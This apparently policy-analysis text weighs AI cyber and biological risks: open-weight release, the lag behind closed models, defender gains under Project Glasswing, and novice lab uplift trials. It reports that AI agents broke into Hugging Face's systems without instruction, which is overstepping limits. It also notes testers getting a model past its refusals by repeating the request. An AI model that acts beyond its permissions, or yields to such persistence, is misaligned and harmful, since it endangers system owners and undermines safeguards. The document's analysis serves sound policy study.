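An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can redistribute copies and run them on private machines. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but users can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without undoing its training, by asking again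 a few times.

Khawam (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) agrees that developers lose control on publication, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the developer's decision to publish. Z.ai, a Chinese company, delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly done this before (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it has since published the weights, and these systems protect only the copies that Z.ai or a cooperative host runs.

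Regulators can also act earlier, on the specialised chips and data centres that developers need for training. After publication, they may still be able to put requirements on companies that host large models for others, but this works only while attackers need large computers. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the most advanced models within a year.

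In the United States, courts might limit any licensing requirement for model weights. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the export rules. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system.

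### Why there may be time to prepare

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the companies that spend most on training are likely to reach a dangerous capability first. Their argument starts from the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than 1,000 dollars in 2017 and about 5 dollars in 2021, because chips did more computing per dollar and developers had found methods that needed less computing.

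As costs fall, more people can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone also gets better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose that this year 100 million pounds buys a model that scores 80 on a test, and 1 million buys one that scores 50. Two years later, 1 million buys a score of 80, but 100 million buys 110. If a model that scores 80 can sabotage a power grid, the big spender has that ability two years before the small one. By the time the small spender catches up, the big one has a better model, which it may be able to use for defence.

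Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing a few large developers can address the most severe risks for a time. Governments could require those developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, so that others can prepare before the capabilities spread. In computer security, these developers' models could find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, though, a better model may not be enough to stop an attack that a weaker one made possible.

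The argument assumes that performance depends mainly on spending. A small team with a new method could reach a dangerous capability cheaply, and a large developer could have one without noticing, since abilities can emerge abruptly. The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling, because the small spender keeps improving after the big one reaches it. A leader that publishes its weights, or loses them to a spy, gives away its advantage immediately. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect some time for preparation, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much.

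### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between closed and open-weight models is the best available estimate of that time, because an attacker turned away by a closed developer can wait for an equally good open model. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. AISI tests only hacking, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, October 2026) provides the newest cyber estimate, using a cyber version of Epoch's index. The table adds two estimates from news reports, one by Lyptus Research, covered by The Decoder, and one by the US government's Center for AI Standards and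 Innovation (CAISI).

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, in National Law Review | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
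| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from differences in method. Epoch AI's estimate is four months if the open model only has to be statistically hard to tell apart from the closed one, and six if it has to score strictly higher. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier on AISI's short tasks, but did worse than one from seven months earlier on AISI's simulated networks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

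Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. AISI's figure may be slightly too high, because its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and a narrower one by July 2026, while the gap Epoch AI measured had widened by a month. Barry's figure is at the upper end of AISI's range.

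The average past lag between closed and open-weight models is a poor guide to how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump in capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027 if the lag were four to seven months. But AISI had cautioned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the biggest recent jumps. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

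Other tests suggest a smaller gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* (2026) reports that when the testing company Vals had models attack mock company networks, a DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, against 81 per cent for an OpenAI system open only to trusted partners. This eight-point difference can't be converted into months, and it may not reflect the hardest tasks, where the closed model's advantage is greatest.

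### Calculating the net benefit

A regulator can put the pieces together in one formula:

net benefit = m × h + V − L

Here m is the number of months gained, h is the harm averted per month, V is the value of defences built in that time, and L is what legitimate users lose.

The months a restriction gains are those between the day attackers would have had the technology without it and the day they get something as good despite it. The open-weight lag is a reasonable estimate of the gain from keeping a model closed, but it overestimates the gain from a rule that stops only one company from publishing its weights. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six weeks, the rule gains six weeks.

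Multiplying by h assumes that harm builds up month by month. If attackers would use the technology for a single large attack, a delay may only postpone it unless defenders use the time. V should include only defences that would not have existed by then without the restriction. The harm averted already reflects defences that people would have finished on the same date without it, so including them in V would count them twice.

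The size of h is very uncertain. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that if the weights of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had escaped in April, cyber attacks would have increased faster but society would have been more or less fine. He pointed out that GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been public for over a month with little sign of disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures later in October, he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). A month is a short trial, and disclosures are an ambiguous measure because defenders also find and report flaws.

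Besides lost sales, L includes the benefits that users would lose. AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a task, study it for safety research and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some of those users are defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

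Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction prevents £10 million of harm a month and costs legitimate users £15 million a month. Defenders with vetted access use the time to build a protection that takes six months to finish. After four months, they have covered only a few systems, which prevents £8 million of harm from later attacks. After seven months, the protection is in place and prevents £50 million of harm.

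| Millions of pounds | 4 months gained | 7 months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 40 | 70 |
| Value of defences built meanwhile | 8 | 50 |
| Loss to legitimate users | −60 | −105 |
| **Net benefit** | **−12** | **15** |

The restriction does more good than harm if it holds for seven months, but not if it holds for only four. Each month of restriction costs 5 million pounds more than the harm it averts, so the restriction is justified only if it lasts long enough for the defence to be finished. With the other figures unchanged, the harm averted each month would have to exceed 13 million pounds to justify a four-month restriction, or about 7.9 million to justify a seven-month one.

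A small amount of evasion can also make a restriction's costs exceed its benefits. If a quarter of the harm comes from attackers who steal the technology or find another supplier, a seven-month restriction averts 52.5 million pounds of harm instead of 70 million, and a net benefit of 15 million pounds becomes a net loss of 2.5 million.

If the restriction also takes the tool away from the people building the defence, as the first intrusion-software rule threatened to do, they may finish none of it. In that case V is zero, and the net loss grows for as long as the restriction holds, from 20 million pounds after four months to 35 million after seven.

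## AI that finds and exploits software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it shared the model with about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so that they could fix their flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It argues that releasing one without them would soon make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Enough evidence has since emerged to test that argument against the premises.

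### Finding, fixing and installing

In 2026, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, used an OpenAI model to examine the code of Vulnerability-Lookup, a free program for tracking software flaws. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, they found four flaws, one of them serious. The program sent users a link for recovering their accounts but never checked whether somebody had already used it. An attacker with an old link might have been able to reset the password and take over the account.

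When a model finds that a piece of code is missing a security check, a developer can use that finding to add the check, but an attacker can use it to exploit the flaw. A request to look for mistakes in code also looks the same whoever sends it, so it is hard to train a model to help developers without also helping attackers.

After a flaw is discovered, defenders have much more left to do than attackers. An attacker has to turn the flaw into a working exploit and find one victim. If the exploit crashes the victim's computer, the attacker can try another. Defenders have to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the developers, who have to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Then every organisation that uses the program has to install the new version, which may mean testing it again and switching off a machine in use.

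AI has mostly sped up the first of these jobs. The later ones depend on people who may be busy, unpaid or unaware that they need to act.

### What attackers gain

The best public tests of attacking ability come from AISI. In its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

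In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model, which finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a network focused on the computers that run industrial machinery, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that network before. By December, as described above, two of OpenAI's later models were finishing AISI's hardest network in every run they completed.

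AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI cannot say by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them.

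These simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders or defensive software. The model also started with access to the network and was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it is inside, but that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

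How much this matters depends on the victim. A large bank has staff watching its network at all hours, so the simulation leaves out most of what would stop an intruder there. It may be fairly close to reality for a dental practice, which has nobody watching at night. An extortionist who doesn't mind which dental practice he attacks can also accept a success rate of 30 per cent.

The tests measure what a model can do when experts set it up and direct it. No group of beginners tried the same networks with and without the model, so the tests do not measure uplift. A beginner might not know how to gain initial access to a network, or how to collect a ransom afterwards.

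Criminals and spies have started to use such tools. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an attack that its spokesman later described as "an AI generated cyber campaign", carried out with a publicly available tool. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) says that the Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Kovacs's *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (2026) reports that the Commission found in November that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people registered with EU Academy, its online training site.

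Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, which uses AI for penetration testing, meaning authorised attempts to break into a client's network. CERT-EU had already seen similar activity against other EU bodies, very probably involving the same tool. The original copy of ARTEX disappeared from the internet in October after reports of misuse, but other people's copies are still available.

This case is good evidence of intent, and it shows that a tool made for defenders can reach attackers. But the damage the Commission has disclosed is modest, and the attackers might have got in without AI. The available statistics also help little, partly because they cover 2025, the year before Mythos. According to El Balad's *وكالة أوروبية*, an Arabic news report on ENISA's latest findings, ideological motives lay behind 57.3 per cent of the incidents recorded that year, and most of those incidents had little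 effect.

A regulator collecting evidence of misuse should exclude attacks that AI agents carry out without a criminal directing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A rule about who may have a model could not have prevented that break-in, because the developer still had the model. The remedy is for developers to contain and monitor their own agents. The AISI results concern cases where people told the model to attack and gave it access to a network, so they show how capable a model is under instruction, not how often it would attack without instruction.

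### What defenders gain

Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a capability first. After about a month, Anthropic and its partners had used the Mythos Preview model to find more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its engineers thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

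All these figures come from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic benefits if people believe them. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and he objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for withholding them, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but outsiders can therefore check only the flaws that developers have already fixed.

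Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and use. The table shows how many of the serious flaws had reached each stage by 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the developers (some unchecked, at the developers' request) | 530 |
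| Fixed | 75 |
| Fix installed by most users | No count published |

Some of the shortfall arose because the reports were only weeks old. Developers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, but some had so many reports that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used a less capable model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This supports Slayton's view that how well defenders do depends more on management than on technology.

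The share of flaws that developers fixed had not risen much by September. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that developers had fixed 97 (6 per cent) of the 1,596 flaws, of every severity, that Anthropic had told them about by 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the records again when the project was almost five months old. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had entered 2,736 of them in its public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, which would be 7 and 15 per cent of the entries. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, but he took his numbers from Anthropic's published records.

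He also compared Claude's severity ratings with the developers'. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. If the headline figure of ten thousand serious flaws is exaggerated to the same degree, it would fall to about 5,600. That is still far more than most software companies would expect to deal with in a month.

Public bodies have done similar work on a smaller scale. British government departments found more than 400 flaws by testing their systems with advanced models, and had patched hundreds of them by June (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*). Poland's national response team used OpenAI models to find six flaws in the software of a popular router brand, and checked each suspected flaw on a real system before publishing. The ENISA and CERT-EU review covered four flaws,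 all of which the developers fixed.

Finding many flaws helps defenders only if attackers would find the same ones. To test this, the security company Echo had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 possible flaws (Mitchell 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). All three models found just one of them, two of the three found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

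Applied to these numbers, the overlap method described earlier gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there are. On average, each model found about 48 possible flaws, and any two models had about 8 in common, which implies a total of roughly 300. Each model therefore found about a sixth of the total, well short of the half at which better tools start to favour defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. A developer who used only one of the AI models would also have missed about five in six of the flaws that an attacker could find with another.

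The estimate is weak because Echo sells security products, the 121 flaws are only possible ones, and three projects are a small sample. Developers can also run several models, and running all three models would have turned up two and a half times as many possible flaws as running one. The overlap may also be greater than estimated, since Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, presumably because somebody else had found them first.

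### How long victims stay exposed

Once a flaw is public, attackers usually produce a working attack within days, and sometimes within hours or minutes. In ENISA's data, this interval is approaching zero. CERT-EU thinks AI tools now find and exploit flaws too quickly for the traditional patch cycle (*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*).

Many defenders take months to install patches. In an ENISA survey, 45 per cent of companies that manage other organisations' computers had taken more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 per cent had gone a full year without assessing their own security (Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026)). Each of these companies may have many customers, all of whom stay exposed while it delays. People who find flaws customarily wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the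 details, so that users have time to install it, but nearly half of the companies surveyed took at least twice that long.

AI could also speed up patching. ENISA expects that some providers of critical services will have to let software install patches automatically, because their own approval procedures take too long. But an automatic update can break a system, and somebody still has to check repairs written by AI. Small organisations may find this harder than large ones.

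Some equipment rarely gets updates. In 2026 attackers used unpatched flaws in old software to hit refrigeration systems in shops and blood banks in France and eight other European countries. Experts quoted by El Balad said that many retailers focus on protecting their payment systems and leave internet-connected equipment to the maintenance staff. As with the pumping station, a temporary restriction helps only if the owner uses the time to disconnect the equipment from the internet. Several European governments similarly shut down their own websites when a flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, left them open to attack.

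### Discoveries that weaken cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics behind encryption. A flaw in an encryption method affects every product that relies on it, so it can affect many more people than a flaw in a single browser.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that American AI companies had recently disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider these discoveries an "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the systems affected, according to The Paypers, a financial news service. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites independent experts who say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

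A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used in encryption, which nobody can currently carry out (Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the attack would need a quantum computer, a machine still in development that could solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. It would work even against "post-quantum" encryption, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers. AI has therefore begun to find weaknesses in post-quantum encryption as well as in the older systems it is due to replace. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies still support the agencies' advice to switch to post-quantum encryption.

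Switching to new encryption methods will take years. American and British officials want large organisations to finish by the start of 2031. A presidential order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems (Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*). The NSA advises isolating and monitoring anything its owners cannot fix immediately.

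Even a quick switch would come too late for some data. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them when they have the means. An upgrade in 2031 will not protect a medical record copied in 2026.

Premise 1 does not yet hold for cryptography, because nobody has shown a practical attack. If somebody finds one, premise 2 will hold for years. Regulators could try to keep the method secret until most organisations had replaced their systems, but somebody else might discover it in the meantime, as happened to GCHQ, or steal it from an AI company. Defenders therefore need to start replacing their systems before anybody shows a practical attack.

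### Two readings of the evidence

Two writers agree that AI helps both attackers and defenders, but disagree about which it will help more. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, Withers (2025) argues that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but gives three reasons why that could change.

First, the best models are becoming expensive to run, and defenders have more to check. Suppose a thorough search of one system costs 10,000 pounds. The hospital group with 200 systems in the earlier example would pay 2 million pounds to search them all, while an attacker could pick five and pay 50,000 pounds. This argument is weaker for software that many organisations share, because when Mozilla pays once to search Firefox, every user benefits. It applies better to systems that only one organisation has, such as a hospital's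 own booking program or network setup.

Withers also worries about attacks that AI carries out from start to finish. A sophisticated operation currently takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which he thinks partly explains why cyber attacks played a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025, when he wrote this, models showed only early signs of managing so many steps. Seven months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on AISI's test network, though no one was trying to stop it.

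His last reason is that AI systems make mistakes, and mistakes harm defenders more. An attacker may not care if their AI breaks one computer in ten, but a hospital cannot let an AI repair its systems if there is even a small chance that the repair will shut down intensive care. ENISA's concern about automatic updates is an example.

Withers does not think the outcome is settled and says the advantage will vary from tool to tool. He recommends better basic security, more research on defensive AI, closer testing of models and stronger enforcement of export controls.

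By contrast, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions make people less safe because they mostly take the tools from defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can search their own software for flaws before releasing it. A skilled team can already break into any organisation it chooses, so it has little to gain from AI. Attackers are also unlikely to rely on a closed model, whose developer can watch them and cut them off, when they can use an open-weight model that is only a few months behind.

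He would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he thinks it more dangerous for the world's computers to depend on Chinese ones. In July 2026 he observed that the crisis supporters of restriction had predicted had not arrived. AI mostly helped attackers with things they were already doing, such as writing deceptive emails.

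Saxe is right that restrictions can keep tools from defenders. ENISA had to negotiate with OpenAI for months before it could use the company's model, and restrictions should not exclude users like ENISA. The attack on the Commission also fits his prediction, since the attackers used a public tool.

Other parts of Saxe's argument are weaker. Skilled attackers can already break into anything, but the worry about Mythos is mainly that unskilled people could do the same. Saxe expects defenders to adopt AI quickly because they are losing, but that seems unlikely of companies that take three months to install a critical patch. These companies struggle to act on the flaws they already know about, and a better tool for finding flaws will not solve that.

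The two may disagree less about policy than they appear to. Monitoring users and banning those who misuse a model is also a restriction, but it burdens honest users much less than refusing them access. Monitoring and bans cannot work once a model's weights are public, so Saxe's two proposals need separate assessments. The case for wide access to closed models is much stronger than the case for publishing new open-weight ones.

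### Which premises hold, for whom and for how long

The evidence for premise 1 is good for small organisations with weak defences. It is incomplete for well-defended organisations, because the published tests included no active defenders, and for beginners, because nobody has measured how much AI helps them attack these networks. The evidence falls well short of showing that a model like Mythos lets a novice shut down a national power grid.

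Premise 2 depends on who is defending, as the table shows.

| Defender | What has to happen | Likely delay | How long premise 2 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of software that updates itself, such as browsers | The developer fixes the flaw and sends out an update | Days to weeks | Briefly, for each flaw |
| Users of open-source software run by volunteers | A volunteer writes the fix and every user installs it | About two weeks for a serious flaw once work begins, plus the backlog and installation | Months |
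| Customers of slow IT companies | The company installs a fix that already exists | Often more than three months | Months, for each flaw |
| Owners of equipment that rarely gets updates | The owner disconnects or replaces it | Years, if it happens at all | Until the owner acts |
| Users of weakened cryptography | Organisations replace their encryption | Until 2031 to 2035 | Years, if somebody finds a practical attack |

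Premise 3 held for a few months. In July, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, which is longer than the lags measured above. GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers as capable as Mythos, became public about five months after Anthropic's announcement. His judgement may be slightly premature, since other estimates put open-weight models six or seven months behind.

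Garrity's count of repairs dates from about the same time, so it shows roughly how defenders used the delay. Large companies such as Mozilla found and fixed hundreds of flaws in their own products. Volunteers had fixed at most 421 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings in open-source software, and Anthropic had reported only about one in ten of the findings to anybody who could fix them. The delay therefore did a good deal to help organisations that could use the model on their own code, along with their customers. It did much less for everyone who depends on volunteers, and almost nothing for the owners of old equipment.

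That pattern also bears on premise 4. A longer restriction would have kept more defenders from using the model, without giving volunteers more hours each day to check reports and write repairs. Paying people to do that work would probably have protected more computers than another month of secrecy. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to gradually shift the company's support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the repairs into use. A regulator who wants to know whether this is working should ask how many vulnerable computers now have the repair installed, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

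## AI and biological weapons

People who say a technology favours attackers often have biology in mind, since vaccines take far longer to reach people than software fixes do. But the evidence on what attackers gain from AI is weaker in biology than in computer security. AISI can build a fake company network and have a model attack it, but nobody could safely or legally run the biological equivalent, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes and test one stage at a time.

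### Chat models and design tools

General chat models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, could help someone with no scientific training because they explain things in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions. Such a person would most likely try to make an existing pathogen or toxin, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian.

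Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, that propose new molecules or whole genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design viruses that attack bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Users need to know what to ask for and have a laboratory to make it in, so these tools mainly help experts. Digi24 quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that, in the hands of equipped researchers, AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it.

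In the formula for expected harm, a chat model mostly raises the chance that an amateur gets through the production stage. A design tool could raise D, the damage from a completed attack, for the few people who would have completed one anyway. The two kinds of tool are becoming harder to separate because chat models are increasingly able to operate design tools.

### What 153 beginners managed

The best evidence about beginners comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet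 alone. Staff trained everyone in safety and in how to use AI models, but taught them no biology. The tasks were stages in making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This result does not show that AI made no difference. The AI group would have had the higher success rate if two more of its members had succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they saw, a trial of this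 size would fail to detect a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three.

The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which gave them more successes to count. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 85 per cent chance that it helped at all. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

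Whether an uplift of 1.42 would matter depends on the harm at stake. In the earlier worked example, where attackers kill 20 people a decade, that uplift in success at the production stage would mean about 8 more deaths a decade, or about 32 at the top of the interval. The same ratios would be far more serious if the weapon could start a pandemic. The trial makes a tenfold improvement unlikely for these models and tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the models probably had no large effect, but that a precise estimate would require a larger sample.

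Some of the more detailed results favour AI. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they learned to grow cells about six days sooner, so more of them might have finished if they had been given more time. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The trial also left out obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the stages together, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

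Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that the models alone often did better than novices using them. Nine in ten participants had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses out of the models, despite the safeguards. A regulator who saw only this study would expect far more uplift than Hong and colleagues found.

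### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The beginners in the laboratory could have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models misled them. Forecasts should depend on which it was, because newer models give better advice but cannot do the manual work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required people to choose materials on a computer before starting the manual work. The original count was that 56 of the 60 people who reached that point had chosen correctly, but many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the manual work. That is 21 per cent of the 56, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle, but 41 per cent of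 the 29.

That comparison somewhat overstates the participants' ability, because the 29 who planned correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Still, bad advice was clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they answer badly worded questions much better than the older models did. A repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models could therefore find more uplift, but nobody has published a comparable one.

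### What developers conclude about newer models

For now, the main evidence on newer models is what their developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with making known weapons, and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. Such safeguards can be a precaution, so they do not by themselves show that a model has reached the threshold.

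Judging whether AI models could help create novel weapons is getting harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for that model and Mythos 5, again concludes that the models do not reach the CB-2 threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model can do that and still fall short of CB-2 because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the current wording requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that makes a good team much faster without replacing its best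 scientist might have crossed the old threshold and does not cross the new one.

Outsiders can check little of this. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are more realistic than a quiz, but slow to repeat for each new model and hard for anyone else to reproduce. A regulator should give Anthropic's finding of "CB-1 but not CB-2" about as much weight as a manufacturer's own crash test.

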